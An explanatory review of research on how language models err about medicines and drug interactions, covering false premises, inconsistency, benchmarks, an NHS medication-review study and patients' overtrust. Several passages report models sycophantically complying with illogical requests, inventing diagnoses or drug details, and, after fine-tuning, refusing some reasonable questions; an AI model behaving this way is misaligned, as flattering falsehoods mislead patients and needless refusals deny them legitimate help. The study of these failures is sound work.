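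Brands sold in only one country are probably harder still, since less has been written about them. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a model that repeatedly misidentified Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate. The model took it for a product containing clopidogrel in one patient, a calcium channel blocker in another and an opioid in a third. Each mistake would introduce false interactions and could hide a real one, because isosorbide mononitrate can cause a dangerous fall in blood pressure when taken with sildenafil (Viagra).

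Familiar names also influence which product a chatbot recommends. *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in which five leading models favoured well-known brands over alternatives with the same active ingredient. The main harm from this preference is higher cost.

### Invented medicines and false premises

A question about a drug implies that the drug exists. Nearly all such questions in the training text concern real drugs, and people usually answer them, so a model's most likely continuation is an answer, even when the drug is made up. *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that models mistook the names of Pokémon characters in medication lists for real drugs.

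The problem extends beyond drug names. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots spread medical misinformation, Mount Sinai finds* describes an August 2025 study in which researchers put made-up medical terms into fictional patient cases. The chatbots often accepted the terms and described the non-existent conditions, symptoms or treatments in detail. When the researchers began the prompt with a one-sentence warning that the information might be inaccurate, the errors fell significantly.

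Members of the same group repeated the test on a newer model. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on a fabricated detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A single corrective prompt that raised the possibility of an error reduced GPT-5's rate to under 8%. Patients are unlikely to add such a prompt themselves, so the developer would have to build it in.

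Making a model less likely to accept invented drugs can also make it miss real ones. When Mo and colleagues had models reason step by step before answering, the models accepted fewer invented drugs but also recognised slightly fewer real ones. A drug approved after a model's training ended is as unfamiliar to it as the invented drug dimicillin, but a patient who takes the new drug needs an answer. Any test of a warning prompt should therefore include new medicines as well as fake ones.

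Many patients misspell drug names or half-remember them from a hospital visit. If a chatbot accepts the garbled name, it may explain a different medicine, and nothing in the text will show the mistake. Missing information can have a similar effect. Sapio (2026) reports in *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* that Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini made up a diagnosis in 18% of cases where the researchers had left out the medical image needed for it.

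### Agreement with an illogical request

A model can go along with a false premise even when it has the fact needed to reject it. After a model has learned from text, developers usually train it further on people's comparisons or ratings of its answers, which makes the kind of answer people prefer more likely. People tend to prefer answers that do what the user asked, so the model may learn to comply with requests it should challenge. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy.

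*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether five models would comply with requests based on a false premise, using 50 drugs that each have one brand name and one generic name. In earlier tests, the models had matched the two names almost perfectly. The researchers then made requests that treated the names as different drugs, much as a patient might ask why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied all 50 times. Meta's Llama 3 70B did best, refusing 21 times.

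Small changes to the prompt helped a good deal. When the prompt allowed refusals, GPT-4o refused 31 of the 50 requests. When the prompt also included an instruction to recall the facts about the drugs first, GPT-4o refused 47 and correctly explained that the names referred to the same medicine. The original failures therefore probably didn't come from a lack of knowledge. But the instruction to recall facts works only if the person writing the prompt can foresee which fact will matter.

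Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-4o-mini on 300 illogical requests paired with refusals. On 100 illogical requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training examples, the model went from refusing 12 to refusing all 100, although it gave the right reason in only 79. The trained model complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests. The researchers consider this an acceptable balance because the model explained its refusals. Twenty requests are too few for a firm estimate, but a chatbot that refused a quarter of reasonable questions about medicines would be of limited use.

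This kind of agreement could cause harm. Someone who believes that Tylenol and acetaminophen are different drugs may take full doses of both and damage their liver. If a person asks a chatbot to confirm that simvastatin and clarithromycin are fine when taken twelve hours apart, an agreeable answer would endorse a precaution that does not work. The models that Chen and colleagues tested are now old and their exact rates are out of date, but GPT-5's tendency to adopt fabricated details suggests that the weakness persists.

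### Risks that the question does not mention

Someone who asks what to take for a chest infection may have mentioned simvastatin several messages earlier, without knowing that it matters. A safe answer has to take the simvastatin into account. A chatbot may overlook it because the illness named in the question strongly predicts the usual treatment, while a remark from earlier in the conversation may have little influence on the answer. The number of drug pairs to check also grows quickly with the number of medicines, because n drugs form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 3 pairs for three drugs and 15 for six.

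*RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,443 simulated consultations, 1,380 about interactions and the rest about contraindications such as a patient's other illnesses. In each, a model had to choose the most appropriate of three drugs. One was unrelated to the patient's symptoms, one suited the symptoms but was unsafe for that patient, and one was both suitable and safe.

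DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025, did best, scoring 59% on contraindications and 38% on interactions. The eight models averaged 28% on interactions, and seven scored below the 33% expected from random guessing. They probably chose the unsafe drug because it fit the symptoms.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models perform worse when the conversation only implies a risk. That is plausible, but they did not test the same risk both stated and implied. The benchmark may also make models look worse than they are. A language model wrote the dialogues, and GPT-4's scores determined which ones were kept. The "safe" option was a drug that treats the same condition and whose database entry did not list the risk in the scenario, so some answers marked correct may be wrong.

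### Different answers to the same question

A chatbot usually picks each piece of text at random, favouring the likelier ones. Suppose a model gives "no interaction" a probability of 60% and a correct warning 40%. Two people who ask the same question could easily get opposite answers, and someone who asked five times would see both answers about 91% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵ − 0.4⁵).

Henry and colleagues measured this in their third GPT-4o test. They wrote 83 lists of three to six medicines, each with at most one interaction according to Lexicomp's checker, and submitted every list five times in separate chats. GPT-4o had to name the interacting pair or reply "No interaction", so it could not express doubt. They then repeated the test with a version that could run one web search before answering. The table gives the median share of correct answers for each Lexicomp grade.

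| Lexicomp grade | Lists | Without search | With search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C: monitor the patient | 30 | 0% | 100% |
| D: consider changing treatment | 23 | 80% | 100% |
| X: avoid the combination | 6 | 40% | 100% |
| No interaction | 24 | 100% | 40% |

Asked about each of the 83 lists five times without search, GPT-4o was right 55% of the time on average and gave more than one answer for 33 lists. Asking again can therefore expose some errors, but a consistent answer is only moderately reassuring. It gave the same answer every time for the other 50 lists, and 17 of those answers were wrong. Fourteen of the 17 concerned grade C interactions, where the wrong answer was most likely a repeated "No interaction".

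Search raised the average to 69% but made the model worse at recognising harmless combinations. With search, it was right all five times for only two of the 24 interaction-free lists, compared with 15 without search. Henry and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a cause, since the model may have reported interactions because it was prompted for them. Another possible cause is that far more web pages are about interactions than about their absence, so a search for several drug names is likely to return a warning.

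### Better scores from newer models

Much of the evidence above comes from models that developers have since replaced, and those older models often did very poorly. Becker's Hospital Review's *Most of ChatGPT's answers to drug questions are wrong* describes an early test at Long Island University in which ChatGPT answered 10 of 39 drug questions satisfactorily and sometimes made up citations. In 2024, another group compared GPT-4 with licensed pharmacists at finding errors in prescriptions. The pharmacists averaged 9.90 points and GPT-4 averaged 5.23.

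A year later, the best models were ahead of pharmacists. In *Human-Level and Beyond*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on a large set of prescription-review questions from Chinese training textbooks and gave 100 of the questions to 27 hospital pharmacists as a two-hour closed-book exam.

| | Best model | Highest-scoring pharmacist rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One correct answer (51 questions) | 94% (Grok 4) | 90% |
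| Several correct answers (10 questions) | 80% (Qwen3) | 23% |
| Short written answers (39 questions) | 0.43 out of 1 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.32 out of 1 |

This is good evidence that leading models now have at least as much textbook knowledge of prescribing errors as practising pharmacists, but weaker evidence that they would do the job better. Pharmacists at work can look things up and question the prescriber, and the exam allowed neither. The textbooks may also have been in the models' training data. Interactions were only part of one of the benchmark's 14 error types. Everyone scored low on the written answers, which most resemble an interaction explanation, partly because an answer that named the wrong type of error scored zero.

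GPT-4o scored 0.23 on the written questions, below the average for every rank of pharmacist and about half Gemini's score. Its failures with dosage forms and interaction lists are therefore weak evidence of how stronger models would perform.

In *Can we trust chatbots for tacrolimus?* (Kudaş, 2026), two transplant pharmacists and a physician graded four models' answers to 150 questions about tacrolimus and similar drugs, without knowing which model wrote each answer. The models scored high, but in a field where small errors matter. Tacrolimus prevents the rejection of a transplanted kidney, but too much of it can damage that kidney.

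| | Accurate and usable | Correct but vague or incomplete | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 137 | 11 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 131 | 12 | 7 |
| Gemini | 128 | 18 | 4 |
| Claude | 130 | 13 | 7 |

On questions about major interactions, the share of accurate and usable answers ranged from 84% for Gemini and Claude to 95% for GPT-5.1, though the differences between the models were not statistically significant. Some wrong answers reversed the effect of an interaction, for example by stating that a drug that blocks the breakdown of tacrolimus would lower tacrolimus levels.

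These figures fit the general trend, but they are weak evidence on their own because the paper contains discrepancies. All four models supposedly answered the same questions, but the paper lists 37 interaction questions for two of them and 38 for the other two. GPT-5.1's accurate answers in the four subject areas add up to 135, but the paper gives the overall total as 137. The limitations section also describes GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 as "simulated next-generation models", although both were real products.

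A small test in the current version of *Open Foundation Models in Healthcare* (2025) supports the same conclusion. A clinician and a pharmacy student rated four models' answers about 12 patient profiles. One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna (2026), averaged at least 4.5 out of 5 on all five measures, including spotting interactions, when it had retrieved documents to draw on. However, the clinician was a co-author of the paper, and a test of 12 profiles could easily miss an uncommon but dangerous error.

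Differences between the models explain part of the gap between these results and RxSafeBench, but the form of the question probably matters too. Kudaş's prompts were direct questions about the drug or interaction, and in the textbook exam the models were told to look for a prescribing error. In RxSafeBench, the model had to notice the danger unprompted. A patient who asks whether two named drugs interact gives the model a similar cue to look for a problem, but one who asks for a cough remedy leaves the model to notice any danger itself, much as in RxSafeBench.

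### Fewer false statements, persistent omissions

Chatbots probably make fewer plainly false statements about well-known substances than they used to. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) describes a man who consulted ChatGPT, replaced table salt with toxic sodium bromide for three months, and spent three weeks in hospital. In October 2026, Illingworth put the man's question and five common health questions to four chatbots. None suggested bromide, and the remaining problem was missing information. One person's informal trial can show that the old error is no longer routine, but not how often it still occurs.

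Even AI products made for professionals still make dangerous errors. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that OpenEvidence, an AI reference tool for clinicians, produced a dangerously high drug dose and misread research. Chatbots also still sound sure of themselves. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a 2026 audit in which five chatbots answered 250 health questions in a consistently confident tone and refused only two. The questions covered subjects such as vaccines and nutrition, so the audit's overall failure rate may not apply to drug interactions.

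Omissions are now more common than errors in some tests. In Kudaş's test of four models, 54 answers were correct but vague or incomplete, and 20 were wrong. *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* reports that ChatGPT, when asked about a missed dose of the HIV drug Biktarvy, advised taking it as soon as possible but did not mention the 18-hour limit on that advice. Without that limit, the advice is wrong for someone who remembers just before the next dose is due.

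Readers can look up a false statement, but they won't notice an omission unless they already know what the answer should contain. Someone taking simvastatin and clarithromycin might read that the drugs interact and that they should watch for muscle pain. That is true, but if the answer leaves out the advice to pause simvastatin, they will probably keep taking both.

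## Errors that arise when a model reviews a patient's medicines

In most of the tests described so far, someone had already picked out the drugs to ask about. In a medication review, the reviewer instead reads a patient's whole record, works out which medicines are causing problems or soon might, and recommends changes. The reviewer checks for interactions, but also for wrong doses, missing blood tests and medicines the patient no longer needs. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, by Normand and colleagues from the British government and several universities, tested a language model on this job using real patient records from north-west England.

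### How the researchers tested the model

The team had access to the records of 2,125,549 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, and chose 300 patients from a test set of 200,000. The first hundred each met at least one prescribing safety indicator, a rule for spotting a known hazard such as an anti-inflammatory painkiller prescribed to someone with a stomach ulcer. The second hundred met no indicators but were similar to the first in age, number of prescriptions and contact with their GP. The last hundred also met none, and were chosen so that the model had flagged 50 of them and not the other 50. The team dropped 23 patients because of poor data, which left 277.

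The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025 for anyone to download, so the researchers could run it inside the secure system that held the records. It received each record as a dated list of diagnoses, prescriptions and test results, and had no access to the BNF or any other reference. It then listed problems, with the evidence for each, and proposed an action.

An experienced clinician marked each review at three levels: whether the model was right that the patient had a problem needing action, whether it had identified all the problems correctly, and whether it had proposed the right action. If a review failed at one level, the clinician did not mark it at the next.

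| | Patients |
| --- | --- |
| **Clinician found a problem** | **206** |
| Model flagged the patient | 206 |
| Model also identified every problem correctly | 121 |
| Model also proposed the right action | 71 |
| **Clinician found no problem** | **71** |
| Model flagged nothing | 59 |

The model flagged a problem in all 206 patients who had one (100% sensitivity) and correctly flagged none in 59 of the 71 who did not (83.1% specificity). However, it proposed the right action for only 71 of the 206 patients with a problem (34%). Its output was therefore fully correct for 130 of the 277 patients (46.9%).

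This is a strict standard, and many of the remaining reviews had some value. The model correctly identified at least one problem for each of the 206 patients who had any. Of the 85 reviews that failed at the second level, 28 listed only real problems but missed others, and 57 included at least one mistaken problem. Of the 50 reviews that failed only on the proposed action, the clinician marked 46 as partly right.

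### Five kinds of failure

Normand and colleagues found 178 separate failures in these reviews and sorted them by cause.

| Cause | Failures | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overconfidence when information is missing | 51 | Stopping a woman's contraceptive pill because of a pregnancy recorded five months earlier, without checking whether she was still pregnant |
| Applying a guideline without adjusting for the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart medicines that a very frail 80-year-old had stopped nine months before |
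| Misreading how care works in practice | 30 | Stopping one of two ramipril tablets that together made up the intended dose |
| Factual error | 25 | Giving the maximum daily dose of citalopram, an antidepressant, as 20 mg for a 49-year-old, when it is 40 mg |
| Unsafe steps towards a sensible goal | 23 | Stopping a contraceptive pill before arranging another method |

Some of these failures involved statins. The model warned of muscle damage in a patient taking low-dose atorvastatin with amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug, although the clinician noted that this interaction matters only with simvastatin or high doses of atorvastatin. In another case, an 84-year-old woman's record contained an instruction to stop simvastatin during a course of antibiotics. The model treated her as still taking it and recommended that she stop immediately.

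Other failures came from reading too much into a gap in the record. One woman with type 1 diabetes had no insulin prescription in her GP record, and the model recommended starting insulin urgently. People with type 1 diabetes cannot live without insulin, so she was almost certainly already getting it from a hospital whose prescriptions did not appear in that record.

The researchers had tried to prevent some of these mistakes by explaining in the prompt that doctors often prescribe two strengths of tablet to make up one dose, and by telling the model to consider whether a patient was near the end of life. The model still made both kinds of error, so these general instructions were not enough.

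### Correct warnings with the wrong action

One patient took methotrexate for a rheumatic disease together with naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller, and the model correctly flagged the interaction. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Managing interactions with methotrexate* states that methotrexate is more likely to build up at high doses and in people whose kidneys already work poorly. It does not rule out the combination, but it recommends caution and specialist advice, and notes that routine monitoring should detect signs of toxicity.

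The model correctly identified that methotrexate interacts with alcohol, but it wrongly recommended withholding methotrexate until the patient had received counselling about drinking less. Interrupting methotrexate can bring the disease back, so the clinician wanted someone to talk to the rheumatologist first.

The prompt probably contributed to this error. Normand and colleagues did not want reviews that only told the reader to seek medical advice, so they required the model to recommend a specific action even when it referred the patient to a specialist. Their example of a correct action began "Stop verapamil immediately", for a patient who was also taking a beta-blocker. The most dangerous failure in the study was the same recommendation, given for a woman with heart failure who was probably taking verapamil to control her heart rate. The match may be a coincidence, since verapamil is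 also unsafe in heart failure, but a prompt that allowed the model to recommend asking a specialist first might have prevented both errors.

The model also recommended stopping drugs too abruptly. A 76-year-old woman with cognitive impairment and constipation took 10 mg of amitriptyline every night. Amitriptyline can worsen both problems because it blocks the chemical messenger acetylcholine. The model identified this risk and recommended stopping the drug immediately and starting a safer one, such as the antidepressant sertraline. The clinician agreed with stopping amitriptyline, but wanted her to reduce the dose over several weeks to avoid withdrawal symptoms.

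Doctors often prescribe low doses of amitriptyline for nerve pain or migraine, and sertraline would be a poor substitute for either. Another clinician might still have been more lenient, because 10 mg is a low dose. The model made a similar mistake with a woman taking sertraline and 60 mg of duloxetine, another antidepressant. It correctly warned of serotonin syndrome but recommended stopping duloxetine at once, although she needed to taper it.

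### False ingredients

The model misidentified Monomil XL, the heart medicine mentioned earlier, in three different ways because of missing knowledge. emc's *Monomil XL 60mg Tablets*, the official product information, lists isosorbide mononitrate, which prevents angina, as the only active ingredient. In two of the three reviews, the model warned that the patient was taking two drugs of the same kind. A doctor who believed the warning might stop Monomil XL and leave the patient unprotected against angina. Anyone who compared the three reviews would have seen that the model was guessing, but a doctor normally reads one patient's review at a time.

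The model's output also listed the ingredients of Zapain, a British painkiller, as tramadol and paracetamol, when they are codeine and paracetamol. This mistake could cause a false alarm about serotonin syndrome for a patient who also takes an antidepressant, because codeine carries much less of that risk than tramadol.

### Whether more medical knowledge would help

Normand and colleagues class only the 25 factual errors as failures of knowledge. They call the other 153 contextual because the model failed to apply its medical knowledge to the patient or to the way the health service works. They conclude that giving models more medical facts, through training or retrieval, would not prevent most of the failures.

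The ratio of contextual to factual errors depends on how one sorts the cases. A reader could learn from a reference book that amitriptyline should be tapered and that nobody makes a 6 mg perindopril tablet, which the model recommended in one review, but the researchers counted both errors as contextual. They also counted as contextual nine cases in which the model overlooked a specific danger, such as methotrexate without the folic acid that patients usually take with it. Moving those nine and the four failures to taper into the factual group would still leave most errors contextual, but by less than four to one (140 to 38).

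The model's results on textbook hazards support the researchers' conclusion. For 52 patients, the clinician confirmed a hazard flagged by a prescribing safety indicator. The model identified that hazard in 43 of them and proposed the right action in 40, or 77%. The marking was easier here because only one problem counted, but 77% is still much higher than 34%. Fixed rules also miss context. The clinician disagreed with the rule for 22 of the 73 patients flagged by an indicator, though 20 of those 22 had some other problem.

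### How much harm the errors could do

The researchers also had a clinician judge what would probably happen if someone followed each faulty recommendation without checking it. The clinician expected no harm in 48.3% of cases, mild harm in 43.5%, and moderate harm, which could mean extra treatment or permanent injury, in 7.5%. In one case, the advice to stop verapamil could have caused severe harm. None seemed likely to cause death.

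The paper describes these as shares of all 178 failures, but they fit a total of 147 much better, which is the number of patients whose reviews were not fully correct. The clinician therefore probably gave each patient one grade. If so, following the model blindly would have caused moderate or severe harm to 12 of the 277 patients, or about 4%. The rate could be higher in urgent care, because a routine review mostly adjusts long-term medicines and often leaves time to reverse a mistake.

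Clinicians sometimes follow harmful advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* describes a tool that 16 primary care clinics in Kenya used in 2024. Physicians who later reviewed 1,469 records found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the clinicians' final notes. The tool also fully removed a risk from the clinician's original notes in 118 cases, so its overall effect on safety is unclear. Its guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of cases and it hallucinated in 3.4%, which suggests that advice can be harmful even when it follows a guideline.

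### Repeated runs and complex patients

Normand and colleagues ran the model ten times per patient and had a language model score each result from 0 to 1 against the clinician's findings. The best and worst scores for the same patient differed by 0.55 on average. The scoring was fairly consistent, so most of this variation came from the reviews. Adding a line stating that the patient was White, Asian or Black made no measurable difference to the average score.

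When the model had flagged a patient in its original review, it flagged that patient again 96.4% of the time. When it had found nothing to act on, it reached the same conclusion only 62.9% of the time. A GP who repeated the review for one of these latter patients could easily get a warning after first being reassured.

The model did worse with complex patients. On a separate score based on the clinician's marks, reviews averaged 0.83 for patients with up to four medicines and 0.65 for those with 15 or more. Fifteen medicines form 105 pairs to check, and the reviewer must also consider more illnesses and test results. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because the model earns full marks for a patient with no problems if it recommends no changes.

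A patient's age, number of medicines and number of long-term conditions together explained only about 10% of the variation in scores. So a clinic could not make the model safe just by using it only for less complicated patients, because it would still make many errors.

### Whether the model influenced the clinician

The clinician could see the model's output while marking the reviews. People who see an answer before forming their own tend to move towards it (anchoring), and trials with doctors have found related problems. In this study, the clinician agreed with the model about all 59 patients it had not flagged. The model may have been right about all of them, or the clinician may have checked them less carefully because the model had not flagged them.

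The researchers could have reduced this doubt. The first screen of the marking software showed only the patient's record, and the clinician used it to decide whether there was enough information to judge the case. If the researchers had also asked for a verdict at that point, they could have compared the model's judgement with an independent one.

The researchers instead tried to estimate the effect of anchoring from the repeated runs. They reasoned that if the model were only as consistent as it had been across those runs, it should agree with the clinician on 198.6 of the 206 patients with a problem (96.4%) and 44.7 of the 71 without one (62.9%), or 87.8% of all 277 patients. It actually agreed on 95.7%, and the researchers attribute at least the difference of 7.9 percentage points to anchoring.

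The real effect of anchoring could be smaller or larger than 7.9 points, so this estimate is not a reliable minimum. The researchers had selected 44 of the 59 unflagged patients because the model had not flagged them. If someone tosses 100 coins and keeps those that land heads, only about half of the kept coins will land heads on the next toss. Similarly, an inconsistent model will look more accurate on patients chosen for its first result than on a fresh run, even if the clinician is completely independent.

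The repeated runs cast doubt on the specificity of 83.1%. If the clinician was right about the 59 unflagged patients, the model would wrongly flag about 37% of them on another run. If the clinician would instead have accepted some of those flags, the answers treated as correct depended partly on what the model had written.

The Dutch study *Conducting Medication Reviews* (ten Hoope, Marongiu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this kind of anchoring by using 51 reviews that a geriatric specialist and a hospital pharmacist had already completed. GPT-4 Turbo's proposals agreed with the professionals' in only 27.7% of cases. The model made 84 incorrect proposals, but also 19 valid ones that the professionals had missed. Anchoring cannot account for the whole difference from the NHS results, because GPT-4 Turbo is an old model. The 19 valid proposals also show that even two professionals can overlook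 problems, and the NHS study relied on one.

### How often a warning is right

Of the 218 patients the model flagged in the NHS study, the clinician found a problem in 206. The positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are correct, was therefore 94.5%. As with the alarms from the interaction models, this share would be lower in a group where fewer patients had problems. The formula is

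PPV = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

where p is the share of patients who have a problem. In this sample p was 74.4%, partly because the researchers had deliberately included so many high-risk patients. If only one patient in ten had a problem, 1,000 patients would include 100 with a problem, all of them flagged, and 900 without one. The model would wrongly flag 16.9% of those 900, or 152 people, so only 100 of its 252 flags would be correct. The table compares these figures with the researchers' own estimate for the general population.

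| Per 1,000 patients | Study sample | If one in ten has a problem | Researchers' population estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with a problem, all flagged | 744 | 100 | 415 |
| Specificity | 83.1% | 83.1% | 92.3% |
| False alarms | 43 | 152 | 45 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 94.5% | 40% | 90.2% |

The population estimate comes from the 95 patients in the third group who had usable data. The clinician confirmed a problem in 46 of the 51 patients the model had flagged and in none of the other 44. The researchers then adjusted for the share of patients the model flags in the wider population (46.3%).

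If that estimate is right, the model's flags would be far more reliable in ordinary practice than the one-in-ten example suggests. But it implies that about four in ten adults need a change to their treatment or monitoring, and that figure depends on the clinician's agreement with the model. If an independent reviewer had confirmed only half the flags and still found no problems in the unflagged patients, the share of adults with a problem would fall to 23% and the predictive value to 50%. The clinician may well have been right, since GPs' records contain many small problems, but the study cannot confirm this.

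Inconsistency could lower the predictive value further. If specificity were 63%, roughly what the repeated runs suggest, and one patient in ten had a problem, fewer than a quarter of the flags would be correct.

A correct flag means only that the patient has some problem. Of the 218 flagged patients, 71 (33%) received a review that was right about every problem and the action to take. A GP would have to review each flagged case in full, which reduces the time the tool could save.

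### Incomplete records and newer models

A full medication review draws on more than a computer record. *A Narrative Review of Medication Optimisation in Older Adults with Polypharmacy* describes a European system that grades reviews by their sources, from those that use only the medication history to those that combine several kinds of information. The NHS test falls in the middle, because the model and the clinician had diagnoses and test results but could not speak to the patient. They also lacked doctors' free-text notes and complete hospital records.

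Prescription records don't reliably show what people take. *Discrepancies in prescribed medications* cites several studies that found considerable differences between the lists given by patients, doctors and pharmacists. Normand and colleagues had hoped to use the coded records as their correct answers, but the codes proved useless for this because doctors changed 30.8% of medicines within three months of a review coded as finding a problem and 30.2% after a review coded as finding none. The study therefore relied on the judgement of one clinician, who saw the same incomplete records as the model. A GP who knew the patients might have disagreed with both.

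The results are also weak evidence of how well the best current models would do. The secure system could not run the largest models available in 2025. The researchers tried five other configurations, including a smaller OpenAI model and two Google models, one of them with medical training, and all five scored lower than the main one. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer did not clearly help.

Tests of newer models show improvement but similar kinds of error. *RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 16 models the records of hospital patients and asked them to pick the right medicines, doses and routes from a list. The list mixed what doctors had prescribed with options that were wrong for that patient. GPT-5 chose exactly the right set 48.7% of the time, GPT-5.4 47.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 46.1%, compared with 21.7% for GPT-4o. These percentages are not comparable with the NHS study's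 46.9%, because choosing new prescriptions in hospital is a different task from reviewing long-term medicines.

Even the leading models in that test sometimes failed to account for facts stated in the record. GPT-5.4 chose the anticoagulant enoxaparin for a patient with a recorded allergy to heparin, a closely related drug. When Chen and colleagues repeated the allergy list at the end of the prompt, 85.4% of such errors disappeared. Repetition cannot help when the record lacks the information, as it did for the woman whose insulin came from the hospital.

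## Whether patients can judge the answers themselves

A GP who reads a model's medication review has the training, and usually the patient's record, needed to reject a bad one, but someone who asks a chatbot at home often has neither. About one in six American adults consult a chatbot for health information at least once a month, according to surveys cited in Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. These users have only their own judgement to protect them from a bad answer.

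### The Oxford trial

Bean and colleagues tested that judgement in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. Participants chose what the person should do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions behind their choice.

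The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searched the web before answering) or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Each group completed 600 scenarios. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
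| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer included one | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot were worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so its success rate was at most about 48%. The groups did about equally well at choosing what to do. Overall, 43% of those choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

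### Where the conversations broke down

Some participants never gave the model all the relevant information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message described only part of the problem. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. Several people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's answer could be.

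Even more information was lost between the models' replies and the participants' final answers. When a model had named a relevant condition, the participant's final answer included one at most about half the time. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. One participant justified a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident".

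The models also made mistakes that a user could hardly have detected. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly advised to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A few participants steered a conversation away from a model's error, so lay users can sometimes correct a model.

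Neither exam scores nor simulated patients would have predicted these results. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about conditions for which participants using them scored below 20%. Language models playing patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their scores on that task were unrelated to which scenarios real people found difficult. RxSafeBench's simulated consultations and the textbook questions that leading models answer better than pharmacists may therefore be weak evidence of how patients would fare with the same models.

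The trial was about diagnosis, and a question about two named drugs is simpler to ask than one about a set of symptoms, so patients might leave out less when they ask it. But the participants left things out even though they all had a written description of the case, and a real patient may not know the relevant facts at all. Participants received £2.25 and were not ill, so they may have tried less hard than someone with a real decision to make.

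The models date from 2024, and stronger ones would probably score higher on their own. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether people using stronger models would also do better. A newer model could get some of the missing information by asking for it, but the user still has to recognise the important part of the reply.

### Trust in inaccurate answers

An earlier experiment tested whether lay readers notice when a medical answer is poor. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on HealthTap, an American telemedicine site, and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians graded the model's answers, and the researchers then classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. Lay participants saw a random mix of doctors' answers, high-accuracy AI answers and low-accuracy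 AI answers.

Ninety-eight participants judged whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer and were right about half the time, no better than chance. Their average confidence was nearly 4 out of 5, whether they were right or wrong. Participants who did not know the source rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors' and were equally inclined to follow either.

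Some of the answers called "inaccurate" here may have been doubtful or incomplete without being false, because an answer fell into the low-accuracy group if most of the physicians marked it "maybe". The doctors' answers were also a modest standard for comparison, since they averaged 47 words and some were hard to follow.

One patient asked whether medical cannabis would interact with two blood-pressure drugs and a pacemaker. The doctor spent much of the reply correcting the patient's idea of what a pacemaker does. The model's reply was easier to read and recommended caution and talking to a healthcare provider. Neither reply mentioned a specific effect to watch for. A patient could reasonably prefer the model's reply and still learn almost nothing about the interaction.

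*Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026) describes a July 2025 experiment in which 1,502 US adults saw conversations where a fictional person received health advice. The researchers randomly told participants that the advice came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained for healthcare, or ChatGPT. Participants found the advice more credible when they thought a human nurse had given it, although they generally regarded the AI advice as competent too.

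Participants judged the advice by how sensible it sounded about as much as by its source, and sometimes more. The researchers wrote some advice to match common expectations and some to be accurate but surprising, such as treating acid reflux when chest discomfort was unlikely to be a heart attack. Participants found the surprising advice less credible, especially when the stakes were high. They were rating advice given to someone else, so they might act differently on advice given to them.

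This tendency could be a particular problem with drug interactions, because the correct advice often sounds odd. Someone who takes simvastatin to protect their heart may be reluctant to pause it while they are ill, and may prefer advice to take it twelve hours apart from the antibiotic, which sounds careful but is useless.

### What a patient does not know

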